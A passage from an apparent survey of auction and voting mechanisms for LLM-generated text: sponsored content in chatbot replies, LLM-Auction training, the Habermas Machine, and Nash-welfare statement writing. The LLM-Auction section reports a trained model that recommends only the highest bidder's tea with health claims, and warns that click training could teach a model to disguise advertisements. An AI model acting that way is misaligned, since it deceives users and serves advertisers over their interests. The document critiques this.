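Always choosing BookHaven would give the highest total value. The random rule instead maximises what Hajiaghayi and colleagues call logarithmic social welfare, Σ vᵢ · qᵢ · log xᵢ, where vᵢ is an advertiser's true value per click. This falls to minus infinity if any advertiser with a positive value has no chance of winning, so every such advertiser gets some exposure. In the test, the random rule reduced ordinary welfare to 66% of its maximum.

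The proofs assume that click-through rates are proportional to the relevance scores, that relevance doesn't depend on earlier segments, and that an advertiser's gains add up across segments. The last assumption is doubtful if one advertiser wins twice, since a reader who has already clicked on BookHaven's link gains little from a second one. Without these assumptions, honesty in each segment doesn't guarantee honesty over the whole reply, as with token auctions.

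A second version picks several advertisements at once and lets the model place them. Over 500 runs with three sentences and three advertisements, its replies were slightly closer to the advertisement-free reply than those from three separate auctions (0.715 against 0.700 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1), but it raised less revenue (0.238 of the maximum against 0.371). The separate auctions produced some awkward sentences, including one in another test that linked the moral questions in a novel to users of BrainChips, a maker of processors. *LERA* (2026) tries to improve the choice of advertisements by retrieving candidates with a quick search and then using a language model to judge their relevance.

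### A reserve price from unsponsored content

In the auction by Hajiaghayi and colleagues, some advertiser wins every segment, however irrelevant its product. Han and Dai avoid this with the reserve price described earlier, which they derive from the organic content:

rᵢ = f(q₀) / qᵢ,

where qᵢ is again the advertisement's relevance, q₀ is that of the organic content, and f converts relevance into value.

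In the main test, a user asks what to visit on a trip to Hawaii. The organic content has a relevance q of 0.80, so its value under f(q) = 2 · q^0.8 is 1.67.

| Advertiser | Relevance | Reserve | Bid | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunWing | 0.62 | $2.70 | $3 | Yes |
| TropicStay | 0.67 | $2.50 | $3 | Yes |
| WanderBite | 0.61 | $2.74 | $2 | No |
| NovaSkin | 0.49 | $3.41 | $2 | No |
| GridPower | 0.59 | $2.84 | $1 | No |

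Over 100 runs with three sentences each, Han and Dai's auction earned 1.64 per advertisement, compared with 1.13 for the older auction without organic content. The 1.64 mostly reflects the value that Han and Dai assigned to organic content, because an advertiser that pays exactly its reserve brings in rᵢ · qᵢ = f(q₀), which is 1.67 for every advertiser. Their auction also showed fewer advertisements, 2.15 per reply instead of 3, so total revenue was nearly the same, at about 3.5 against 3.4. When no advertiser could appear twice in a reply, their auction's total revenue was lower, at about 2.7 against 3.2. Showing fewer advertisements may also explain why their auction's replies stayed closer to those without advertising.

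Han and Dai state that including an advertisement raises expected welfare if and only if the advertiser's value is at least its reserve. This holds if the organic content takes over the selection weight of every excluded advertisement, as their proof assumes. But the auction rescales all the remaining weights, so an excluded advertisement's weight also goes to its rivals. An advertisement then raises welfare only if its bid times its relevance is above the weighted average of everything else.

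The theorem can fail as a result. Suppose SunWing values a click at $2.80, which is above its reserve. Its product is 2.80 × 0.62 = 1.74, but the average for TropicStay and the organic content is 1.83, so including SunWing lowers the average to 1.80. SunWing would need a value of at least $2.95 to raise welfare. The failure doesn't give anyone a reason to lie, because the reserve doesn't depend on any bid and the payments still follow Myerson's formula. A designer can make the theorem true by giving the excluded weight to the organic content.

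The version that places several advertisements in one segment has a more serious flaw. It excludes advertisers that bid below their reserves and then charges the rest VCG prices, which can be lower than the reserves. In the Hawaii test, it earned 1.07 per advertisement, although each would have brought in at least 1.25 at the reserve prices. An advertiser whose value is just below its reserve can therefore bid just above the reserve, win, and pay less than its value. This contradicts the theorem that the auction is strategyproof. The proof doesn't account for how an advertiser's bid affects which sets of advertisements the auction considers. Myerson's formula, applied from the reserve upwards, would remove the incentive to overbid.

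### Placing advertisements in a generated answer

A platform can also insert self-contained advertisements between the passages of an answer. *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the platform knows how often readers would click on each advertisement in each position if it were the only one shown. An advertisement for running shoes might get many clicks after a product comparison and few after a note on delivery. The platform chooses which advertisements to show, where to put them and in what order the passages appear.

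Advertisements also take clicks from one another, and Balseiro and colleagues model this in two ways. In the logit model, readers consider all the advertisements together and click on at most one. If an advertisement's click-through rate is p when shown alone, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its rate when shown with others is its odds divided by one plus the sum of all the advertisements' odds. In the cascade model, readers go through the advertisements in order and stop at their first click. If two advertisements would each have a rate of 1/2 when shown alone, their rates when shown together are 1/3 each in the logit model, and 1/2 and 1/4 in the cascade model.

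For logit readers, Balseiro and colleagues give an efficient way to find the arrangement with the highest welfare, so the platform can use VCG. For cascade readers, they have no efficient exact method. One of their algorithms guarantees almost a quarter of the optimal welfare, but they could not show that it is monotone. Another is monotone, but its guarantee weakens as the number of positions grows. They left open whether a monotone rule could guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible welfare, and two papers answered this in October 2026.

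Both papers explain why monotonicity is difficult here. *Truthful by Omission* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with advertisers A, B and C and room for two advertisements. The platform chooses the pair by the logit formula, but readers follow the cascade model. When A bids $1.07, the platform picks A and C, with A first, and readers click on A 80% of the time. When A raises its bid to $1.08, the best pair becomes A and B, with B first, and A's click-through rate drops to 56%. No payment rule can make honest bidding optimal in such an auction.

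*A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Gao and Cai, 2026) reports a similar failure in the simplified welfare measure behind the older fixed-fraction algorithm. Even if the platform maximises that measure exactly, an advertiser's click-through rate can fall from 48.6% to 38.3% when it raises its bid from 0.40 to 0.60.

Both papers solve the problem by leaving out some of the selected advertisements at random. Early advertisements get more readers, so the platform omits them more often. Jiang and colleagues always show one chosen advertisement last and keep each earlier one with probability

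1 / (1 + the sum of the click-through rates alone of this advertisement and the later ones, except the last).

Every selected advertisement then gets the same fraction of the clicks it would get alone. Liu and colleagues don't need to control the order. With the omissions in their improved version, cascade readers click at exactly the rates of the logit model. The table compares the methods for three advertisements.

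| Click-through rate | Ad 1 | Ad 2 | Ad 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| All three shown in order | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| With omissions, Jiang and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| With omissions, Liu and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The omissions lose some clicks, lowering the total from 0.88 to 0.79 or 0.76, but they make each advertiser's click-through rate follow a simple formula, so the platform can find the best selection exactly. Because the omission probabilities for each selection don't depend on the bids, the platform is running VCG on a fixed list of lotteries, much as MOSAIC runs it on a fixed list of replies. Honest bidding is therefore optimal on average over the omissions and clicks. The platform can charge per click, and an honest advertiser never pays more for a click than the click is worth to it.

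Each auction achieves at least half of the highest welfare possible when the passages can be put in any order. Liu and colleagues prove that no rule that keeps the order of the passages can guarantee a larger fraction in general, even if it ignores incentives. The bound is much better when clicks are rare. If the platform shows at most K advertisements and none has a click-through rate above δ, the highest possible welfare is at most 2 − (1 − δ)^(K−1) times what the auction achieves. With three advertisements and click-through rates of at most 5%, the auction achieves at least 91% of the highest possible welfare.

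In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, their auction averaged 85% to 93% of the optimum, compared with 35% to 49% for the older monotone algorithm. Liu and colleagues report that their auction averaged 89% to 96% when it could show several advertisements.

These results require accurate click-through rates. When Jiang and colleagues added large errors to the rates, average welfare fell to 78% of the optimum and the worst case fell to 26%, below the guaranteed 50%. They note that honest bidding may also no longer be optimal, because the omissions then fail to balance the clicks.

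The proofs also treat each advertisement as a separate block. Jiang and colleagues assume that changing the order of the advertisements doesn't affect how often readers would click on each one alone. Liu and colleagues fix the answer and the order of its passages before anyone bids, and assume that removing one advertisement doesn't change the click-through rates of the others, except by freeing the clicks it would have taken. A platform can test this by comparing replies with and without an advertisement. The assumption is plausible for a labelled box between two paragraphs. It is much less plausible if the model includes a product in its argument, because removing the product would mean rewriting the text around it.

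## Training the model to respond to bids

A platform can also leave the choice of advertisements to the model that writes the reply. Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese retail company Alibaba built their auction, LLM-Auction, this way. The prompt contains the user's question, a user profile, every candidate advertisement and every bid. The model then writes one reply, which determines the products that appear, where they appear, and how warmly the text recommends them. An advertiser gets an expected number of clicks for its bid, averaged over the replies the model might write.

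An ordinary model takes almost no notice of bids in its prompt, so the platform has to train it to respond to them.

### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current model answers users' questions, and the platform records which advertisements they click.
2. A small network learns from these records to predict the chance of a click on each advertisement, given the question, the user and the full reply.
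3. The model writes several new replies to each question, with fresh random bids in the prompt, and the platform scores them.
4. The platform pairs the highest-scoring reply with each reply that trails it by more than a set margin. It then trains the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely, using direct preference optimization.

The next round starts from the updated model. Repeating the loop matters because a click predictor fitted to the old model's replies may be inaccurate for the new model's replies.

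In the experiments, the score of a reply y was

R(y) = Σ bᵢ · cᵢ(y) − 10 · N² − 500 · E,

where bᵢ is advertiser i's bid per click, cᵢ(y) is the predicted chance of a click on its advertisement, N is the number of advertisements in the reply, and E is 1 if the reply breaks the formatting rules and 0 otherwise. An advertisement with a bid of 60 and a 50% chance of a click adds 30 points. The first advertisement in a reply costs 10 points, the second 30 and the third 50, so this one is worth including on its own but not as the third.

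### Theorems about the ideal model

Zhao and colleagues prove two theorems about the ideal allocation, which maximises the value of clicks minus the penalties. One of the penalties is a KL penalty, with weight β, for departing from the model as it was before training.

The first theorem is that the ideal allocation is monotone. Let L be the best way of answering when an advertiser bids low and H the best way when it bids high. L scores at least as well as H at the low bid, and H scores at least as well as L at the high bid. Raising the bid changes each score only by the increase in the bid times the advertiser's expected clicks, so H must bring at least as many expected clicks as L. This argument needs the penalties to be the same at both bids, so the original model must ignore the advertiser's bid.

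The second theorem is that expected clicks change continuously with the bids if the original model's probabilities do. A slightly higher bid brings slightly more clicks, whereas in an auction for fixed slots it brings either no extra clicks or a sudden jump.

Neither theorem covers the trained network. The ideal allocation is optimised separately for each combination of bids, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so an update that improves its replies to a bid of 80 can worsen its replies to a bid of 40. The theory also assumes that the click predictor is right on average. A model that perfectly maximised wrong predictions would be monotone in predicted clicks, but an advertiser that raised its bid could still get fewer real clicks.

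The training method doesn't quite optimise for the ideal allocation either. It treats the highest-scoring reply as the winner whether it leads by 11 points or by 200, so the model doesn't learn the size of the lead. Each round also penalises departures from the previous round's model instead of the original one, so the replies can drift further from the original model's with every round.

### Why advertisers pay their full bids

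Zhao and colleagues rejected strategyproof payments because they take too much computation. With 100 advertisers, the platform would need 101 sums over all possible replies, one that includes every advertiser and 100 that each leave out a different one. Han and Dai can write their payments as a short formula only because their auction chooses among a few sources.

Search engines have often used a rule that is easier to compute, the generalised second-price auction, in which an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its slot. When clicks change continuously with the bid, any lower bid would lose some clicks, so the lowest bid that keeps them all is the advertiser's own. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a first-price rule, which charges advertisers their full bids whenever a user clicks.

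As in other first-price auctions, advertisers do better by bidding less than their value, which economists call bid shading. If v is an advertiser's value per click, its best bid under the ideal allocation satisfies

b = v − β · E[c] / Var(c),

where E[c] and Var(c) are the mean and variance of its chance of a click across the replies the model might write at that bid. The variance is high when some likely replies serve the advertiser much better than others. A bid then has a lot of influence, and cutting it would lose many clicks, so the advertiser shades less.

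Suppose the only bidder is an advertiser that values a click at $5. A reply either mentions the advertiser, with a 2% chance of a click, or doesn't. The original model mentions the advertiser in 20% of its replies, and β is 2 cents.

| | Bid | Chance of a mention | Pays per reply | Keeps per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First price, honest bid | $5.00 | 97% | 9.7 cents | 0 |
| First price, best bid | $2.05 | 66% | 2.7 cents | 3.9 cents |
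| First price, no bid | $0 | 20% | 0 | 2.0 cents |
| Strategyproof payment, honest bid | $5.00 | 97% | 2.9 cents | 6.8 cents |

Under the first-price rule, an advertiser that bids its true value does worse than if it had bid nothing and relied on the mentions the model makes anyway. Once the advertiser bids below that value, the platform in this example earns slightly less than it would with strategyproof payments.

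The formula is hard to use because the bid appears on both sides of it, and the mean and variance depend on rivals' bids and on the user's question. β is also not simply the setting used in training, because of how the platform labels the pairs. Advertisers would have to find good bids by trial and error. Zhao and colleagues prove that the bidding game has an equilibrium, possibly one in which advertisers randomise their bids, but the proof doesn't establish how far below their values advertisers would bid.

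A platform could estimate strategyproof payments without computing the impossible sums. For each advertiser, it would pick a random number between zero and the advertiser's bid and have the model write a second, hidden reply with that number as the bid. It would charge the advertiser's bid times the difference between the predicted click rates of the two replies. On average, this charge equals Myerson's payment. A single charge can be negative, and the model has to write an extra reply for every advertiser. Honest bidding is optimal only if the trained model is monotone and the click predictions are accurate.

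### Advertisers with a return target

Some advertisers set a target return, such as $2 of value for every dollar they spend, and want as many clicks as the target allows. Under the first-price rule, an advertiser that values a click at $5 and has a target of 2 can bid at most $2.50. If the allocation is monotone, no lower bid brings it more clicks, whatever its rivals do. Zhao and colleagues count this as honest bidding because the advertiser reports its value divided by its target. It has no reason to bid less, since it places no value on money saved beyond the target.

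This result assumes that the target applies to each reply separately. An advertiser that only has to meet its target over a whole campaign could bid very little on questions where the model would mention it anyway, then use the savings to bid more than $2.50 on others.

### If the trained model isn't monotone

Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*, point out that a trained model may lose clicks for an advertiser by promoting it too insistently, so a higher bid can bring fewer clicks. They offer two remedies. The first, ironing, smooths out these dips in the click rate. Suppose an advertiser's click rate is 4% for bids from $3 to $4 but only 3% for bids from $4 to $5. The platform could treat every bid from $3 to $5 alike, with an even mix of the two kinds of reply and a click rate of 3.5%. The second remedy keeps the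 replies as they are and sets prices that minimize the most an advertiser could gain by bidding dishonestly. Both remedies require the platform to know how the click rate varies with the bid, including where it dips.

They also describe an auction that is monotone by construction. A bid of k buys k candidate replies, and the user sees the one with the highest predicted click score. Adding candidates can't lower the expected highest score. But in their example, increasing the bid from 1 to 30 raised the average score only from 0.621 to 0.689, on a scale from 0 to 1, and required the platform to generate 30 times as many replies.

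### Tests with simulated users

There are no public records of clicks on advertisements inside chatbot replies, so Zhao and colleagues simulated the users. They invented 3,000 user profiles with five questions each, and used 12,000 questions for training and 3,000 for testing. The candidate advertisements were 100 real ones from an online shop, with random bids from 1 to 100. The same small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the replies and simulated the users' clicks.

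| Method | Value of clicks per question | Advertisements per reply | Share clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70 | 4.4 | 44% |
| Auction over retrieved advertisements | 82 | 3.0 | 44% |
| MOSAIC | 107 | 3.3 | 55% |
| LLM-Auction | 171 | 2.4 | 76% |
| LLM-Auction without a click predictor | 223 | 2.6 | 92% |

The version in the last row learned directly from the simulated users' clicks on every sampled reply, data that a real platform could never collect. Its lead over the standard version shows how much prediction errors reduce performance. When the predictor wasn't given the reply's text, the value of clicks fell to 76, barely above that of the untrained model.

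The first column is better read as the value of the clicks than as what a platform would earn. Zhao and colleagues call it revenue because they charged advertisers their full bids in every auction, but they kept those bids fixed. Advertisers who have to pay their full bids would bid less than a click is worth to them.

To test monotonicity, Zhao and colleagues picked one advertisement for each test question, varied its bid from 1 to 100 in steps of about 10, and counted clicks. The untrained model showed no clear relationship between bids and clicks, but after three rounds of training, higher bids consistently brought more clicks. However, these are totals over many questions. The incentive guarantee depends on what happens on each question, and they don't report how often a higher bid reduced an advertiser's clicks on a particular one. They did examine one question closely, with 200 replies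 at each bid from 1 to 100, and found that clicks rose gradually. With 200 replies, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way when the click rate is near 50%, so small dips could easily go unnoticed.

The simulation is good evidence that a model can learn to respond to bids, but much weaker evidence about real users, who click on only a small fraction of the advertisements they see. The simulated users also had instructions to favour advertisements that blended into the text and to click on nothing if a reply contained too many advertisements. LLM-Auction may partly have learned to satisfy those instructions.

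As a check, three people judged 703 advertisements on behalf of the invented users. The simulated user agreed with the majority 75% of the time, while all three people agreed on 95% of the advertisements. Stronger models did only slightly better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 80%. Turner-Smith and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they replaced advertisements with ones for unrelated products. Excluding ties, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the unrelated product a lower click score in 67% of cases and GPT-5.5 did so in 60%, although the test used only 15 pairs.

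The scoring rule also doesn't measure whether a reply is true or useful. In one published example, a user asked for herbal teas suitable for older people. Before training, the model recommended two ordinary teas and added an advertised one at the end. After training, it recommended only the highest bidder's tea in the sample replies and made claims about its health benefits. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system would also need to score accuracy, disclosure and trust.

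### What the auctions cost to run

LLM-Auction's main attraction is that the platform writes only one reply. The table gives the approximate number of model runs needed for a 200-token reply with ten advertisers, counting one run for each token written and one for each finished text scored.

| Design | Model runs per reply | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Token auction | 2,000 | Every advertiser's model runs at every token |
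| MOSAIC with 20 candidates | 4,220 | None |
| Best of k candidates, with a bid of 10 | 2,010 | Rises with the bid |
| Prominence and retrieval auctions | About 200 | Relevance scores or click predictions |
| LLM-Auction, first price | About 200 | Training, and a longer prompt |
| LLM-Auction with hidden replies for payments | About 2,200 | The same |

Each round of training took Zhao and colleagues about two hours on 32 graphics processors, not counting the time to collect replies and clicks. A platform with thousands of advertisers couldn't fit them all into the prompt and would need to select a few first. If that selection depends on bids, it has to be monotone too.

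### What chat services sell

OpenAI's advertising in ChatGPT looks much more like a conventional auction for placements than like LLM-Auction. In *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, Osmundson (2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns, and the system runs auctions and serves sponsored placements. When OpenAI announced its plans in January 2026, it said that ads would be labelled, would appear below the answers and would not influence them. Under that policy, advertisers can buy a place next to an answer but not a change in its wording. Zhao and colleagues describe earlier advertising by Perplexity, Microsoft and Google as fixed slots attached to replies, though their sources for this date from 2023 and 2024.

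Advertisers in 63 countries can buy space in ChatGPT and can bid per click or per thousand views (Torossian, 2026, *Ads in ChatGPT*). *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports prices from $3 to $22 per click and notes that OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the range. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) estimates that a ChatGPT click is worth about 26 cents if advertisers expect the same return as from Google, but one known account paid $1.72. In the US data covered by *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* (Southern, 2026), most advertisers saw no sales from visits through ChatGPT ads.

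If clicks are a poor guide to sales even for separate placements, a model trained to maximise clicks could learn to write replies that attract visitors who don't buy. The platform could train the model on purchases instead, but these are rarer, so it would need more data.

There is little evidence on how advertisements inside replies affect users. Turner-Smith and colleagues cite 2025 research by Tang, Sun and colleagues, who found that a substantial share of readers failed to recognise a sponsored recommendation even when the chatbot disclosed the sponsorship. This is a particular concern for LLM-Auction. A click counts the same in training whether or not the user knew the recommendation was paid for, so the model will learn to disguise advertisements if disguised ones get more clicks.

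## Writing one statement for a group

A group that writes a common statement without payments to compensate those who lose out has to build fairness into the voting or the writing. The best-known system, the Habermas Machine, has a language model draft many statements and holds votes to choose one. Blair and Larson instead apply a fairness rule while the model is writing.

### Drafting first, then voting

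The Habermas Machine comes from Google DeepMind and takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works for a group of about five people who answer a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
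2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
3. A smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks one draft.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winning drafts. The participants rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's initial statement.
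6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system goes through steps 2 to 5 again with the critiques as additional input, which produces a revised statement.

Finally, participants say whether they prefer the initial statement or the revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The drafting model learned from group statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the ranking model learned from earlier participants' rankings. This training mattered more than size, since the system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that had only received instructions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, attributes most of the participants' support for the statements to the simulated election in steps 3 and 4.

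The Schulze method starts by comparing every pair of drafts. If one draft beats each of the others by a majority, it wins. Sometimes no draft does, as when seven people rank drafts A, B and C like this: three prefer A to B to C, two prefer B to C to A, and two prefer C to A to B. Then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The method then compares chains of victories, scoring each chain by the number of votes for the winner in its weakest link. The chain from A through B to C has 5 votes at each link, and C's victory over A has only 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because the chain from B back to A includes the 4-vote link, so A wins.

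Tessler and colleagues chose this method because identical drafts don't split the vote, so ten copies of one compromise do as well as a single copy would. The method also uses only rankings, so nobody has to judge whether one person's strong dislike outweighs another's mild approval. But by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, people can still sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings in the final vote, and they may also be able to steer the drafts by writing slanted opinions.

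### The trials

The team collected its data in 2023 from 5,734 adults in the UK. In the comparison with human mediators, 439 people formed 75 groups, and one randomly chosen member of each group acted as the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

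The machine wrote longer statements, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and length affected the ratings. Participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found them clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. The machine's lead over the amateur mediators was modest, and the comparison left out the critiques, but the machine wrote a statement in seconds while the mediators took minutes.

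Critiques improved the statements. In three further trials with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. Another trial, with 245 people, tested whether people preferred revised statements only because they had put more work into them. All participants wrote critiques, but only some of the new statements took the critiques into account, and participants ranked those statements higher.

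Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue, which grew by about eight points on average. That is a small shift, roughly what would happen if one person in 25 moved from the minority to the majority. Agreement didn't change when 372 other people only read and rated each other's opinions. However, in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly after human mediators had written the more popular statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

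To check whether the machine's statements left out minority opinions, the researchers used a model that turns text into numbers to place opinions and statements on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, which suggests that critiques gave dissenters some extra influence. These weights are averages over many groups, so the minority in any one group could still have had no influence.

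The researchers repeated the procedure with a demographically representative sample of 200 people, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for the statements was about as high as before, and agreement within groups rose again. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one included no expert testimony.

### What people were agreeing to

Flechtner argues that the trials can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model found wording that everyone could accept. The participants' answers partly support the second explanation. They reported no change in their views in 60% of rounds, and reported moving closer to the group in only 30%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had first written. Many people may therefore have found a better description of what they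 already thought, or been willing to sign a fair summary of the disagreement. Either outcome may be enough for a group that only needs an agreed text, but these answers are weak evidence that the procedure changes minds.

Participants also knew that an algorithm had produced the statements. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, suggest that people may have rated the system favourably because they thought it was objective, without understanding the design choices behind its rankings and training. A trial could test this by telling half the participants that a person had written the same statements.

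AI can also help people prepare for a discussion that they then hold themselves. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 people in 391 small groups. In some groups, people talked with a chatbot that helped them think through their own views before they met. These groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of quality than those of groups that did no such preparation, and the benefit was largest in groups that disagreed. The chatbot doesn't write a group statement, but people could use it before writing opinions for a system that does.

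*Habermolt* (2026) keeps the Schulze method but changes who writes the drafts. Each person has an AI representative that remembers their views, writes a draft statement and ranks the other representatives' drafts. Every participant therefore has a draft in the election, whereas the Habermas Machine has no mechanism to ensure that its drafts cover the range of opinion. When people correct their representative, the system recalculates the result.

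Nobody has shown that these procedures work for very large groups. Tessler and colleagues worry that a statement written to please thousands of people would be short and bland, and that nobody could check whether it reflected their opinions. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time in two further rounds. People could inspect the statement at each level, but this might protect the overall majority less well. If six in ten were enough to prevail at every level, a view held by only 216 of the 1,000 people could determine the final statement.

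### A tree of possible statements

The Habermas Machine accounts for fairness only after the model has written the drafts. Blair and Larson object that the model therefore determines which compromises the group can consider. They treat writing as a series of choices in a tree. The root is an empty text, each branch adds a token, and each path that reaches an end marker is a complete statement. A reference model, given everyone's opinions, proposes a few likely tokens at each branching point.

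Each person is represented by a separate language model, which is either trained on that person's preferences or prompted with their opinion. The person's utility for a complete statement is the probability that this model assigns to it. Blair and Larson look for a lottery over all the statements in the tree that maximises the product of everyone's expected utilities, known as Nash welfare. The product is zero if anyone's expected utility is zero, so the rule can't leave one person with zero expected utility just to please the rest. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which lottery wins, so different people's utilities don't need to be on a common scale.

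Suppose two people get a utility of 1 from statement A and 0 from statement B, and a third person gets the reverse. If the lottery picks A with probability p and B otherwise, the product of the three expected utilities is p² · (1 − p), which is highest when p is 2/3.

| Lottery | Each supporter of A gets | Supporter of B gets | Product | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | B's supporter |
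| A or B with equal chances | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.125 | A's two supporters |
| A with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.148 | Nobody |

The last column applies the idea of the core to lotteries. A group S out of n people controls a share |S|/n of the probability. It can block a lottery p if there is another lottery p′ with

(|S|/n) · Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for every member i, where Uᵢ is that person's expected utility, and with a strict improvement for at least one of them. The group gets to use only its own share of the probability and counts the rest as worth nothing. If the rule always picks A, the third person can use a one-third share to choose B, which gives an expected utility of 1/3 instead of 0. If the rule picks A with probability 2/3, the third person already gets 1/3. A's supporters together control two-thirds of the probability, and they already get 2/3 each. One supporter of A can't gain by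 joining the supporter of B either, because their combined share would have to go entirely to A just to keep the first one from losing. The lottery is therefore in the core.

### Why the lottery is in the core

The same holds for every lottery that maximises the product, provided that everyone can get a positive utility. Let p\* be such a lottery. Shifting a little probability from p\* to any other lottery p′ can't increase the product, and taking the logarithm of the product and differentiating turns this into

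Σ Uᵢ(p′) / Uᵢ(p\*) ≤ n,

with the sum running over all n people. If a group S could block p\*, this ratio would be at least n/|S| for each of its members and higher for at least one. The members' ratios alone would then add up to more than n, which is impossible.

In the example, the winning lottery is equivalent to drawing a person at random and using that person's favourite statement. This changes if the tree contains a good compromise. Suppose all three people value a statement C at 0.7. Always choosing C gives a product of 0.343, more than double the best product without it, and no mixture with A or B does better. In this example, the winning lottery always chooses a compromise that everyone values equally if its value is at least 2/3.

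The guarantee applies before the draw. Without a compromise, the group gets B one time in three, although two of its three members see no value in it. A group that makes many similar decisions might accept this, but it's harder to defend for a single statement that everyone has to accept. Blair and Larson recommend using the output as material for further discussion instead of as a binding decision.

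Using probabilities as utilities also makes compromise harder than it should be, because small differences multiply over a whole text. A 50-token compromise that is 1% less likely per token than someone's favourite has only 61% of the favourite's utility. If that were true for all three people in the example, the compromise would no longer win outright, although they might barely notice the difference between it and their favourites. The length bias described earlier adds to the problem.

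### Turning the lottery into a way of writing

Once the computer has found the best lottery over complete statements, it can write a statement one token at a time. At each step, it adds up the probabilities of all the statements that begin with the text so far. The chance that it picks a given token next is the share of that total from statements that continue with that token.

For example, suppose the lottery gives these probabilities:

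| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Keep the library open late | 1/2 |
| Keep the library open Sundays | 1/6 |
| Close the library | 1/3 |

The first word is "Keep" with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and "Close" otherwise. After "Keep the library open", the next word is "late" with probability (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. The full statement that ends in "late" then has probability 2/3 × 3/4, which is the intended 1/2. Blair and Larson prove that every statement in the tree gets its intended probability this way, so the token-by-token procedure is also in the core. It avoids the problem that Chan and colleagues found with merging probabilities at each token, because the fairness calculation already includes how every sentence ends.

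The computer must first list every statement, which is difficult because even two options for each of 50 tokens give about 10¹⁵ statements. Blair and Larson confirmed the core property by computer on an artificial tree with three options at each of four steps, or 81 statements. In that tree, groups had more and more reason to object as their preferences became more polarised, both when the statement with the highest total utility was chosen and when one was chosen at random.

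### What a smaller tree can lose

Blair and Larson suggest choosing several tokens at a time to make the calculation manageable. With two options for each block of ten tokens, a 50-token statement requires five choices, so there are only 32 possible statements. The best lottery over these 32 is still in the core, but this only means that no group can do better using the same 32 statements. Blair and Larson compare this to an election, where voters judge the result only against the candidates who ran.

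They also prove that there is no limit to how much a smaller tree can reduce the best product. For any number R, they construct a case with two people in which the full tree's best product is more than R times the smaller tree's. Suppose both people value statement X at 0.9 and statement Y at 0.01, and the smaller tree leaves out X. The best product falls from 0.81 to 0.0001, a factor of 8,100. If they valued Y at 0.001, the factor would be 810,000. In both cases, always choosing Y is in the core of the smaller tree, because no group can propose a statement that the tree leaves out.

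The product overstates each person's loss. In the first case, each person's utility falls by a factor of 90, so the product falls by a factor of 8,100. But the individual loss has no limit either. The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't imply that sensible blocks of text usually lose this much. Adding statements to the tree can never reduce the best product, so a designer can keep enlarging the tree while time allows. MOSAIC can suffer the same kind of loss when its candidate replies are poor.

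### Searching for a single statement

A group that wants one definite statement can't use a lottery. For this case, Blair and Larson try to make the least satisfied person's score, the log probability of the statement under that person's model, as high as possible. Checking every statement would take too long, so they test two shortcuts:

- **Beam search** keeps a fixed number of promising partial texts, such as four. It extends each of them by every proposed token and keeps the four results that score best for the least satisfied person.
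- **Finite lookahead** examines every continuation up to a few tokens ahead, adds only the first token of the best one, and then looks ahead again.

Beam search can discard a text that starts badly but would have ended well. Looking ahead helps when a sentence begins with a controversial point and then qualifies it, but only if the qualification comes soon enough. After either search, the language model tidies the wording, so the final statement may differ from the one the search found.

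Blair and Larson compared these methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine trials, running each method three times per question. They scored each statement by its highest perplexity for any member of the group, so lower scores are better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the average log probability per token. A perplexity of 4 means that the member's model gave the tokens a typical probability of 1/4.

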